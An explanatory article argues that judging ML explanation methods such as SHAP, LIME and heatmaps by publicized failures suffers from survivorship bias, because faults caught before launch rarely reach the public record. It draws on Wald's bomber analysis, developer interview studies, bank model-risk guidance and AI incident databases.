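# Survivorship bias in judging explanation methods by publicized deployment failures

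## What is survivorship bias, and how does it enter the case against explanation methods?

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing a conclusion from the cases that came through a filter while overlooking the ones it removed. For example, a comparison of the investment funds still open today will overstate how well funds do, because many of the worst have closed.

The same error may affect how people judge explanation methods, the techniques that show what a machine-learning model's output depends on. A fault is a property of the model that would cause wrong or harmful decisions in use, such as reliance on a misleading cue. If a developer finds a fault with one of these methods and fixes it before launch, it causes no failure to report. The public record (news, court files, research papers and databases of AI incidents) may therefore lack the cases in which the methods worked. Journalists,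 courts, affected people and outside researchers exposed most of the well-known failures of deployed algorithms, and someone who looks only at those failures could conclude that explanation methods find little.

### Explanation methods and other ways of checking a model

The most common explanation methods give each input a score, called its feature importance, for its influence on the output. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs as if they were players in a cooperative game. Suppose a loan model gives the average applicant a 30% chance of repaying. For one applicant, knowing only her income raises the figure to 50%, knowing only her age raises it to 40%, and knowing both raises it to 80%. Income adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 30 points. Age gets 20 by the same calculation,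 and the two add up to the 50-point difference between her prediction and the average applicant's. The computation needed for exact values grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so in practice people use approximations.

LIME, another importance method, makes many slightly altered copies of one application, collects the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted formula to those outputs. In that formula, each extra $1,000 of income might add half a point for applicants close to this one. The altered copies are a random sample, so LIME's scores can change with the sample. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a company serving financial institutions that found LIME's explanations at odds with human intuition.

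For images, the scores can form a heatmap over the picture. A second company in the same study works on detecting drivers' facial expressions from video, and when its model reports a smile, the engineers expect the heatmap to highlight the mouth. This company also relies partly on models that are readable by design. Separate neural networks detect closed eyes, yawns and so on, and a simple model combines their outputs into a verdict on drowsiness, so an engineer can see which sign counted. (The networks underneath remain opaque.)

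Counterfactual explanations give the smallest change to an input that would flip the decision. Bhatt and colleagues' example is a rejected applicant who would have got the loan with $5,000 more income. Formally, for an input x and a classifier f, the counterfactual is the point c that minimizes a distance d(x, c) subject to f(c) ≠ f(x). The nearest such point may be useless as advice if, for example, it requires the applicant to be five years younger.

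Finally, some tools read a neural network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the AI company Anthropic, which analyzed activations during a 2025 safety audit of its model Claude.

Model inspection means examining a model with any of these methods. Output testing checks only whether the model's answers are right. An outcome audit compares a system's decisions with what later happened, or across groups of people, without looking inside the model. For example, if a lending model relies too heavily on postcode, inspection could show a high importance score for postcode. An output test would run the model on old applications and count the errors, but it could miss the problem if the old data contain the same pattern. An outcome audit would compare refusals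 and repayments across neighborhoods after a year of use.

Inspection, unlike output testing, is meant to find out what a model's output depends on. It doesn't necessarily require access to the model's internals. LIME counts as inspection, though it only needs to send the model inputs and collect answers. Orgad and colleagues write that standard evaluations detect failures but cannot explain their origins. Banks already keep the two activities separate. The US guidance that Bhatt and colleagues' interviewees follow lists a model's conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis as separate parts of validation, and the interviewees saw explanation methods as a tool for evaluating conceptual soundness.

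### Wald's aircraft

The standard illustration of survivorship bias is a popular story about Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group during the Second World War. In the story, the military wants to armor the fuselage, where returning bombers show the most holes, and Wald tells them to armor the engines, because planes hit there did not come back. Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* examines the documents and finds very little evidence for the best parts of the story. Wald's memoranda contain no advice on armor. But the story has some basis. W. Allen Wallis, who directed the group, later wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald devised methods for estimating how vulnerable each part was.

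The memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), set out those methods. In one worked example, 359 of 400 hypothetical bombers return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. The other 41 are lost, so nobody can count their hits.

Wald assumes that enemy fire brought down every lost plane and that each hit is equally dangerous, however many came before it. Let q be the chance that a plane survives a hit. If a share bⱼ of all the planes took exactly j hits, then a fraction qʲ of those came home, so the share seen returning with j hits is aⱼ = bⱼqʲ. Turned around, bⱼ = aⱼ/qʲ. Every plane that took no hits returned, so the planes that took at least one hit make up 1 − a₀ of the total, which gives

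a₁/q + a₂/q² + a₃/q³ + a₄/q⁴ = 1 − a₀.

Here a₀ is 0.600 and the other shares are 0.170, 0.072, 0.030 and 0.025. The solution is q = 0.85, so we can infer that a hit downs a plane 15% of the time, even though nobody could examine the downed planes.

Wald next estimates how dangerous a hit to each part of the plane is. The returning planes have 202 hits, including 78 on the fuselage and only 39 on the engines. He assumes that all hits, including those on lost planes, are distributed in proportion to the area of each part. The engines make up 35 of the plane's 130 square feet, or 26.9%, so about 269 of every 1,000 hits strike an engine. Of those 1,000 hits, 850 don't bring the plane down. Engine hits make up 19.3% of these 850 (the 39 out of 202), or 164. A plane therefore survives 164 of 269 engine hits, or 61%, and the remaining 39% are fatal. The same calculation for the fuselage gives 328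 survivable hits out of 346.

| Part | Share of surface area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that a hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23% | 27% | 2% |

In general, the chance of surviving a hit on part i is q multiplied by the part's share of the hits on returning planes and divided by its share of all hits. The share of all hits cannot be calculated from the returning planes alone. Wald illustrates this with a plane divided into two areas, where every hit on the returning planes is in the first. The guns may never strike the second area, or every hit there may be fatal, and the data fit both explanations equally well. An analyst needs other information to choose between them. Wald suggests using the known dispersion of the guns, or running an experiment that fires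 dummy bullets and records where they land.

### The argument from publicized failures

The case against explanation methods that draws on the public record goes roughly like this:

1. Outsiders found most of the publicized failures of deployed algorithms.
2. Few of those discoveries came from model inspection.
3. If inspection were good at finding faults, it would account for a fair share of the known discoveries.
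4. So model inspection finds little.

Step 1 has decent support. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, credit regulators, academics, journalists, law firms and other third parties with some of the most striking findings of algorithmic harm. *AI auditing* (2024) compares kinds of audit and reports that those by journalists had the most impactful outcomes. The standard example is the news organization ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a tool US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms and found that the public, affected people and their advocates discovered and diagnosed the problems. In one case, an algorithm in Arkansas cut Medicaid beneficiaries' home care hours, and nobody in the state could explain why. Beneficiaries, legal advocates and the press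 fought it until a state court invalidated the system.

It is less clear how far this supports the word "most", because a study of campaigns will naturally find campaigners. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) starts from incidents instead. In 19 of its 36 verifiable public cases, no monitoring alert fired, and the problem came to light through an audit, a manual review or a user complaint. But some of those reviewers may have worked for the developer, so the 19 cases can't be read as a count of outside discoveries.

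The evidence for step 2 is thinner but supports the same conclusion. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of 62 audits of public-facing algorithms, calls code auditing under-explored. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) sets out the usual classification of audits: code audits, noninvasive user audits, scraping, "sock puppet" audits with fake accounts, and crowdsourced audits. Code audits are the closest of these to applying an explanation method, though not the same, because only they examine how the system works inside.

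One reason for that is limited access. Raji and colleagues note that external parties may have no direct access to the system, and Orgad and colleagues note that most interpretability methods need the model's weights and activations. Even LIME needs permission to submit large numbers of altered inputs. An outsider who found a fault by comparing outcomes has usually not tried inspection and found that it failed, which weakens step 3 even before accounting for survivorship bias.

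### The missing catches

The survivorship objection also applies to step 3, which treats the public record as a fair sample of the faults people have found, though it probably isn't one. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between an event and a public incident database. The first requires that a harm occur and be detectable, so it excludes pre-launch catches, which are faults that the developer or its reviewers find before the system handles real cases. The AI Incident Database, one of the largest such collections, likewise defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed the database when it held 962 incidents, which contributors had assembled from publicly available media reports.

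Researchers who use these databases know that they are incomplete, but mostly worry about missing escaped faults, which are faults still present when a system goes into use. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that every one reached the record through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and that slow harms rarely produce a reportable event. Better reporting would add more escaped faults to the databases, but not faults caught before launch, because no harm followed from them. The wider public record does contain a few early cases, since some of the algorithms that Johnson and colleagues studied never reached deployment, but most of the abandonments came after launch.

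This gap matters more because explanation methods seem to be mainly a tool for developers. Bhatt and colleagues found that engineers mostly use them to audit models before deployment. Suppose inspection with these methods caught 60 of every 100 faults before launch, and the developers fixed them without telling anyone. The published failures would all come from the 40 faults that inspection missed. If inspection caught nothing, there would be more failures to publish, but in both cases the public record would show no faults that inspection found before launch.

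The objection shows only that step 4 doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2. It gives no reason to think that inspection catches 60 faults in 100, or even 5. It also doesn't address doubts about explanation methods that have other grounds. Orgad and colleagues report "mounting concern" that much interpretability research has had no practical impact. Their evidence includes a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering language models. That comparison doesn't depend on who discovered which public failure.

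The parallel with Wald is also inexact. Wald could examine the aircraft that came back and had to infer what happened to the lost ones. With published AI failures, we see the faults that escaped pre-launch review but not the ones it caught. If we treat faults as the bombers and review as the enemy fire, the survivors are visible in both cases. But the hidden cases now count in favor of the method being judged, so ignoring them may make inspection look worse than it is, whereas ignoring the lost planes makes the engines look safer than they are.

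A bigger difference is that Wald knew how many bombers had set out. In the example, 400 set out and 359 returned, so he had exactly 41 losses to account for. Nobody has a comparable figure for the faults present in models before launch, and some faults that remain after launch also stay hidden because no one notices or reports the harm. The AI case is easier in one respect, because a developer that fixed a fault before launch may still have a record of it, whereas Wald could not examine the lost bombers.

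## How are explanation methods used before launch?

The survivorship objection depends on developers inspecting their models before launch and acting on what they find. If they rarely do, explanation methods have had few pre-launch successes for the public record to omit.

Most of the evidence comes from interviews and surveys, and much of it shows only that developers use explanation methods. A developer who uses one may find no fault, or may find a fault and launch the model anyway, in which case the fault remains in the launched model and may end up in the news. Supporting the survivorship bias objection requires cases in which a developer found a fault this way and therefore repaired the model, limited its use or cancelled the launch.

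### Interviews with developers in 2020

Bhatt and colleagues spoke to about fifty people at about thirty organizations and found that engineers mostly use explanations to audit models before deployment. That finding comes only from the roughly thirty people, at about twenty organizations, who described how they already used the methods. The other twenty or so were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not use explanation tools. Most of them struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs, and some hoped that explanations would narrow down the cause.

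In these interviews, the people reading explanations were engineers rather than the people whom a model's decisions affect. The interviewers picked the first group because its teams didn't use the tools, so the sizes of the two groups can't be used to estimate how many developers inspect their models. Most of the organizations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works on good practice, and about half were academic or nonprofit bodies. A typical company launching a model in 2020 may well have inspected it less than these organizations did.

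One of the organizations helps financial institutions explain their credit-risk models. An institution's data scientists first train a model to the accuracy they want, and its risk analysts run stress tests. Loan officers and other decision-makers then check the outputs and consider whether they would override them. After that, the company computes Shapley values, and the analysts review them before launch to see whether the model relies on the features a human would use for the same task.

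Bhatt and colleagues mention no fault that this review exposed and no launch that it changed, so the case is evidence that explanations are used before launch, but not that the review works or fails. The interview questions they list cover which methods an organization uses, who reads the explanations and how the organization decides when to use them, but not what the explanations revealed.

The company that monitors drivers' faces did find a fault in its detector for raised cheeks, which its engineers had trained on the same data as their smile detector but with different labels. People raise their cheeks when they smile, so a model can detect raised cheeks fairly well from the mouth, and this one did. An accuracy test on similar videos could easily miss the problem, because smiles and raised cheeks occur together there too. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that simple heatmap techniques can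 detect misleading cues of this kind.

Bhatt and colleagues don't report whether the engineers repaired the cheek detector, or whether it was already in use when the engineers noticed the fault. They do present the company's partly readable drowsiness system as one way it combats misleading cues, and experience with faults like this one may have prompted that design decision.

The same company's engineers could study the heatmaps for one video, but not for 100 million frames. Averaging the heatmaps didn't help, because a pixel that shows a mouth in one frame may show a window in the next. Inspecting individual heatmaps covers a small sample, so it can miss a fault that appears only in unusual scenes.

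Another weakness is that organizations generally check explanations against the judgment of domain experts, which they treat as the truth, as Bhatt and colleagues found. A reviewer who does this will notice if a credit model relies on something bizarre, but she may pass one that relies too heavily on postcode if she already expects postcode to matter. In some organizations, executives wanted explanations and producing them became a formality, so nobody examined them closely.

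### Do data scientists notice what an explanation shows?

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues asked six data scientists at a large technology company which problems they commonly met, then built six such problems into a task. The task used 1994 US census data and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists worked through it, each with one of two randomly assigned tools.

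Six of them had a generalized additive model, which is designed to be readable. Its prediction is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, so a user can plot the curve for age and see exactly what age contributes. The other five had a less readable model and SHAP, a software package that computes approximate Shapley values.

For one of the problems, the researchers took 10% of the people with high incomes and changed their age to 38, the average in the data. Analysts often fill in missing values with the average. The model then learned that 38-year-olds are unusually likely to be rich, and the plot for age showed a spike. One participant accepted the spike: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it."

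| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled with the average | A spike in predicted income at age 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Outdated data | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three different labels for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Education entered twice, under two names | 3 of 11 |
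| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours cut into four uneven groups | 3 of 11 |
| Too few examples to learn from | A request to improve the model by studying 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

The two problems that most participants noticed hardly required a plot. Anyone can doubt that a model from 1994 still works, for example. On the other four problems, participants noticed 11 out of a possible 44 (25%), even though Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any mention of confusion or suspicion and their questions had already pointed to the relevant input. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

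The experiment shows that a trained person can look at a plot that clearly displays a fault and still move on. Its 25% figure is not a general catch rate, meaning the share of all faults present before launch that a method finds. The sample was tiny, and most participants didn't know the dataset, whereas developers usually know their own. There was also no group without a tool, so we can't tell how many problems people would have noticed from the data alone.

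Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists using the same data and models. About half saw scrambled explanations, in which the least important inputs appeared as the most important and vice versa. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all groups, about two-thirds of participants rated it favorably, often because the accuracy figures looked good and, in their experience, that was enough.

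This is some of the best evidence on whether people act on findings when deciding whether to deploy a model, and it suggests that they often don't. The decision was hypothetical, so nobody stood to lose money or reputation by approving a bad model. Participants with more machine learning experience gave lower deployment ratings, so a company that assigns its reviews to experienced people may do better than the survey average.

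For each of the three kinds of plot, fewer than 6% of participants could accurately describe what the scores meant. The additive model's plots were easier to read than SHAP's. In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) found similarly limited understanding among 26 medical and policy researchers who regularly use explanations to understand models. All had used both LIME and SHAP, but only eleven understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood those of any other method. Twenty-four disliked having no way to tell how accurate an explanation was.

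### Accuracy first, explanations later

Developers also have to decide when to look for faults. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) gave 18 practitioners a hypothetical model that recognizes rooms for blind people and asked whether it was ready to deploy. In the scenario, an intern had trained the model on pictures from the web. The researchers hid several faults in the material. For example, televisions appeared in every living room and nowhere else, so the model might have learned to recognize televisions rather than living rooms. The web pictures were also much glossier than the photos a blind user would take at home.

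The participants described aloud what they would do. Heatmaps were almost the only explanation method they mentioned. They would use them to trace errors back to problems in the training data, check whether the model had learned anything sensible, make a final check before release, and explain the model to clients. The least experienced participants mentioned only tracing errors.

Most participants started from the model's errors. Some said they would examine the model's cues afterwards, and others said they wouldn't if accuracy was high enough. One, referring to heatmaps called saliency maps, said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore." A few argued that a cue that looks wrong to a human is acceptable if the model's answers are right. Among participants with moderate or high experience in computer vision, three-quarters discussed searching for hidden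 faults only after the interviewers prompted them.

Inspecting explanations adds most when a model gets the right answers for the wrong reasons, since an output test will reveal wrong answers anyway. If teams turn to heatmaps mainly after a test has shown errors, then the test found many of the faults they caught before launch, and the heatmap only helped to explain them. These catches would still be missing from the public record, but they would be weak evidence that explanation methods find faults, so they would do little to support the survivorship objection.

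Balayn and colleagues recorded what practitioners said they would do with an imaginary model, and they may be more or less careful at work. The study supports the claim that practitioners use heatmaps before launch, including as a final check, but it didn't follow any real launches, so it can't show how often the check finds a problem. The remarks about high accuracy suggest that some practitioners would launch a model even after seeing that it relied on a wrong cue.

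### Has practice changed since?

Explanation methods don't appear to be used much before launch, judging by the newer studies. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, most of them German. Practitioners still frequently used SHAP and LIME to understand their models. Three of the 14 described explanations as a possible debugging tool for developers. The researchers concluded that industry has no standard framework for deciding what explanations a system needs.

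*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews about models that process text, held between December 2023 and September 2024 with 15 people, ten of them in industry. About 73% reported low satisfaction with the explanation methods they used, and a common difficulty was judging whether an explanation was good. The group is small and self-selected. The researchers contacted 94 experts, of whom 14 agreed to take part, and found the remaining participant through a referral.

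Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the strongest negative claim. They write that explanations rarely influence real workflows and that people often generate and then discard them. If that is right, the hidden successes are few. Their evidence includes a survey of 34 people with direct experience of explanation methods, and its results are more mixed than the claim:

- 18 of the 34 used explanations to debug or improve a model, and 3 to comply with regulations.
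- 13 had trouble fitting the methods into their existing workflow.
- 15 didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation.
- 15 said the methods had helped significantly with their goals, and another 11 said moderately. Only one said they hadn't helped at all.

People can be satisfied with an explanation that changes nothing. More than half of the respondents wanted to understand patterns in their data or to increase trust, and an explanation can serve either goal without exposing a fault. Eight respondents had not checked whether their explanations were correct. The survey's questions covered how much a method had helped, but not whether it had revealed a fault or changed a launch. The survey therefore supports the claim that these methods are used, but offers only indirect evidence about whether they reveal faults or change launches.

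About 71% of the survey's respondents worked in academia and 18% in industry, so the survey is weak evidence about commercial launches. Moshkovitz and colleagues also warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. That bias would make the methods look better than they are, whereas the public record makes them look worse because it leaves out problems they caught before launch.

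Moshkovitz and colleagues report separately on nine further respondents who used only models that are readable by design. Seven said this had helped significantly and two said moderately. The sample is too small to prove much, but the result fits Kaur and colleagues' finding that the additive model was easier to read. Grouping all explanation methods together may hide differences between them.

Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explanation methods from leading machine-learning conferences. About 76% claimed to demonstrate a practical effect, such as debugging a model or identifying a misleading cue, and only 11% included a study with human users. The literature therefore contains many faults that researchers found in experiments but very little about what development teams found in the weeks before a launch.

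Nobody seems to have repeated Bhatt and colleagues' interviews on a larger scale. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers and product owners at news organizations, still cites Bhatt and colleagues for the finding that engineers mainly use explanations for debugging and development, and Kaur and colleagues for the finding that data scientists over-trust explanation tools. As of late 2026, the evidence on industry practice comes largely from interviews conducted before 2020 and from small samples since.

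### What bank regulators expect

Banking is the industry with the best reason to inspect models before launch. Data scientists in finance told Bhatt and colleagues that every machine-learning model must pass an internal audit, with reviews by risk and legal teams. The guidance behind this was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. It divided validation into three parts:

- Conceptual soundness concerns whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense. For this part, the interviewees wanted to change inputs slightly and watch the output, since a large jump can indicate an unstable model.
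- Ongoing monitoring concerns whether the model keeps working as customers, products and markets change.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened in reality.

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

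The new document keeps the three parts. Validation should generally come before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may start using the model earlier, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. Explanation methods have a small place in the guidance. Under conceptual soundness, the regulators name "interpretability measures" and benchmarking (comparison with other models) among the assessments that may be more practical than evaluating a model's theory. A bank could therefore follow the guidance without using an explanation method.

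A bank can also do outcomes analysis before launch by running a new model on old cases and comparing its predictions with the known results. Suppose a bank finds this way that its model underestimates defaults among small businesses, and fixes it. The public will probably never hear of that fault, but the bank found it without using an explanation method. Evidence that banks catch many faults before launch would therefore not, by itself, show that explanation methods catch many.

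After a finding, the guidance calls for "effective challenge", which means critical review by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing in the organization to get a model changed. Kaur and colleagues' participants, who noticed something odd and still rated the model ready, show why that might be necessary. But the guidance is not evidence of what banks do, and it is not binding. The Federal Reserve states that it will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though it may act on unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor management of model risk.

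The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. The accounting firm KPMG reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks should manage the risks of AI models, including those two kinds.

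## Why do faults found after launch become public while those found before it stay private?

A fault that harms people after launch gives them, their lawyers and reporters a reason to publicize it. Some developers inspect their models before launch and presumably find some faults that way. If they fix a fault then, few outsiders know it existed, and the people who do know usually gain nothing by mentioning it.

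### One fault, two outcomes

Suppose a bank's new lending model relies too heavily on postcode. If the bank launches it, the model will refuse some applicants who would have repaid their loans. A few of them complain to the bank or to a regulator, and one finds a lawyer. A reporter who hears from several of them compares refusals across neighborhoods. None of these people needs to look inside the model, because they are all working from its decisions.

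Johnson and colleagues studied several campaigns that went roughly this way. Pittsburgh experimented with a predictive policing algorithm for more than a year before a public report revealed it. Carnegie Mellon University students filed a records request and learned that the city had not meaningfully consulted the communities it was policing with the algorithm. Oregon's human services department spent four years on a pilot that predicted child maltreatment, then decided to stop two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about it. Lawsuits take longer, and lawyers for Medicaid beneficiaries in Idaho spent over $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to secure a settlement.

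A fault in a launched system also has many chances to become public, since one publicized harm can be enough to expose it. Suppose a fault harms n people, and each case has an independent chance r of reaching the public. The chance that the fault becomes public is then 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 1 in 10,000, a fault that harms 100 people has about a 1% chance of becoming public, while one that harms 10,000 people has about a 63% chance. The second figure is likely to be too high, because real cases aren't independent. If one victim fails to recognize a harm, the next will probably miss it too. But the formula helps explain why so many known faults come from widely used systems. It also gives zero for a fault that harms nobody, and such a fault becomes public only if someone who knows about it discloses it.

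Now suppose a reviewer at the bank notices a high importance score for postcode before launch, and the team removes that input and retrains the model. The fault has not led the bank to refuse anyone, so no applicant has a complaint to take to a lawyer, and reporters have no decisions to compare.

The bank's staff could publish what they found, but they have several reasons not to. A useful account would describe the model's inputs and training data, which the bank probably treats as trade secrets. If lawyers directed the review, legal privilege may keep its findings out of court, and the bank could lose that protection by publishing them. Bank supervisors may learn of the fault during an examination, but in the US their findings are confidential, and the bank generally can't release them. Publishing could also damage the bank's reputation, because customers might wonder whether its older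 models had the same problem.

Fear of punishment also discourages disclosure. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries. They point out that a voluntary system won't work if the reports go to a regulator that may fine companies for what they disclose. The bank might likewise fear a fine for admitting that it nearly launched a discriminatory model.

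Faults found before launch may often go unreported without anyone deciding to conceal them. Chappidi and Singh (2026) note in *To Build or Not to Build?* that organizations document abandoned projects less formally and that practitioners think of them less readily. The same is probably true of a fault that took an afternoon to fix. All of these are reasons to expect that developers leave faults unreported, but we can't tell from them how many.

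Timing matters mainly because it affects who knows about the fault. When outsiders examine a system before launch, their findings can become public. In Missouri, legal aid organizations and outside researchers worked with home care nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm for allocating care would affect 1,200 patients. Tenants in Brooklyn campaigned against facial recognition that their landlord planned to install. Both cases are in Johnson and colleagues' collection. Occasionally a company's internal discovery also becomes public, as with Amazon's experimental hiring tool.

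### Six filters between a harm and a database

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes six filters between an event and a public incident database. A fault caught before launch fails the first, which requires a detectable harm. Some people might hope to solve the problem by dropping that requirement, so it is still worth checking whether the fault would pass the other five.

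| Filter | The bank launches the faulty model | The bank fixes the fault before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: a harm occurs and people can detect it | Applicants know that the bank refused them, but may not see the pattern | No harm occurs |
| Attribution: someone recognizes the harm as an AI failure | Someone must connect the refusals with the model | The reviewer already knows the cause |
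| Recording: someone creates a record, and it survives | Complaints, refusal letters, court files | Possibly an internal review or a note of the change |
| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | An applicant or lawyer contacts a reporter | The record stays inside the bank |
| Capture: the database picks up the report | A contributor submits the article | There is no article to submit |
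| Scope: the report fits the database's definitions | A harm fits | A fault that harmed nobody usually doesn't |

A fault caught before launch is easier to attribute than one found afterward, since the reviewer knows exactly what went wrong. It may also be recorded. But it would stay private even if databases did not require harm, because the people who hold the record have no reason to share it. A database that changed only its definitions would therefore gain few faults caught before launch.

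Any of these six filters can also keep an escaped fault out of the database. If a harm had an even chance of passing each one, only 1 in 64 would get in. In practice the chances vary widely. Harms that are sudden, dramatic and clearly due to AI are likely to get in, especially if the victims speak English and have money. The framework's examples are a US chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and a self-driving car in a fatal crash.

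Its example of a harm unlikely to be included resembles the bank's. A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalizes people in certain postcodes. No individual has the resources to sue, no journalist reports on it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having named the pattern.

This complicates the survivorship objection. Importance scores ought to catch faults like reliance on postcode. If such faults rarely become public even when they are missed before launch, the record will contain few of the methods' misses as well as few of their catches. We could then learn little from the published cases about how well the methods work on this kind of fault.

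The framework also includes an estimate of how many harms the databases miss. By this estimate, there were about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025 in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and some of the 12 described safety tests or many cases at once. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, but the databases have clearly missed nearly all of these harms.

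Even so, the fault behind them is well known because a few suicides led to lawsuits and news coverage. A record can therefore omit almost every harm and still include the fault, if some of the harms are terrible enough to attract attention.

### Near misses and hazards

Incident databases do accept some events in which nobody was harmed. Four stages that Wei and Heim distinguish help show which ones. A *hazard* is a condition of the system itself, such as the model's reliance on postcode. It becomes a *situation* when the system is exposed to the outside world, and the situation may lead to a *near miss* or a *harm event*. The fault that the bank fixes before launch never gets past the hazard stage.

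In 2026, the framework's researchers counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors who corresponded with the people who run the database said they submitted incidents they happened to read about. According to Wei and Heim, most of the top contributors come from civil society, which means few developers are entering faults from their own files.

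*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) currently defines an incident as a specific event in which an AI system helped to cause harm or near harm, and requires at least one source to support the account. Near harm means that something independent of the system prevented the harm. An event counts as near harm if a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard then worked as intended.

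A pre-launch review seems closer to the second robot, since its purpose is to stop faults before they reach anyone. Atherton and McGregor address such cases more directly by excluding, by default, model errors that stay inside testing and have no consequential use. An editor can make an exception only if the source describes a concrete event that meets the tests for causation and harm.

The AI Incident Database has a separate category, the "issue", for a harm that has yet to occur or be detected. One of its examples is a report that small changes to street signs can fool machine-learning algorithms, which counts as an issue because nobody had exploited the weakness. If the bank published its finding, an editor might file it as an issue, but it would fit poorly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) describes issues as often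 being "incidents waiting to happen", and the bank has already fixed its fault. Either way, researchers who count the database's incidents would leave it out.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger monitor with different definitions. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an "incident" as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and a "hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The monitor has no separate category for near misses, so a narrowly avoided collision would presumably count as a hazard.

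The OECD's definition of a hazard is broad enough to include a fault in an unreleased model, because it mentions development as well as use. By mid-2026 the OECD's monitor contained 5,312 hazards and 9,218 incidents, all drawn from the news. A commercial service groups news articles into events, and language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The monitor therefore can't include a fault that no news outlet has covered, even if it fits the definition.

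The AI Incident Database's rules would exclude most faults caught before launch, and although the OECD's rules would allow some of them, its collection method never picks those up.

### Abandoned systems, in public and in private

Given these filters, we would expect pre-launch cases to be missing from the public record. To check this, we need to compare public cases with cases that came from developers. Chappidi and Singh provide the best direct comparison, though it covers systems that organizations abandoned rather than faults they fixed.

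Their public cases come from the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. They searched its 2,109 entries for responses such as "termination", "withdrawal" or "scrapped" and found 143. They removed 52 that involved no AI system or in which the organization had only updated the system or later reinstated it. That left 91 abandoned systems, 77 of which had been dropped after deployment.

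To learn about private cases, Chappidi and Singh surveyed people who commission, build or oversee AI systems. The 28 respondents with usable answers described 12 systems their organizations had abandoned, 11 of which never reached deployment. The 11 include two dropped during "model retraining", which can also happen after launch, and without them the count is nine.

| | Public repository | Practitioner survey |
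|---|---|---|
| Abandoned systems | 91 | 12 |
| Dropped after deployment | 77 (85%) | 1 (8%) |
| Ethical concerns played a part | 81 (89%) | 3 (25%) |
| Lack of money, time or expertise played a part | 4 (4%) | 6 (50%) |

The survey is small, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. If most abandoned projects end before deployment, as the survey suggests, someone who relied on the repository would get the timing almost exactly backwards. The repository is also misleading about why projects are abandoned. Nearly all of its cases involve ethical concerns, as expected in a collection of controversies, whereas the practitioners mostly described technical and organizational problems.

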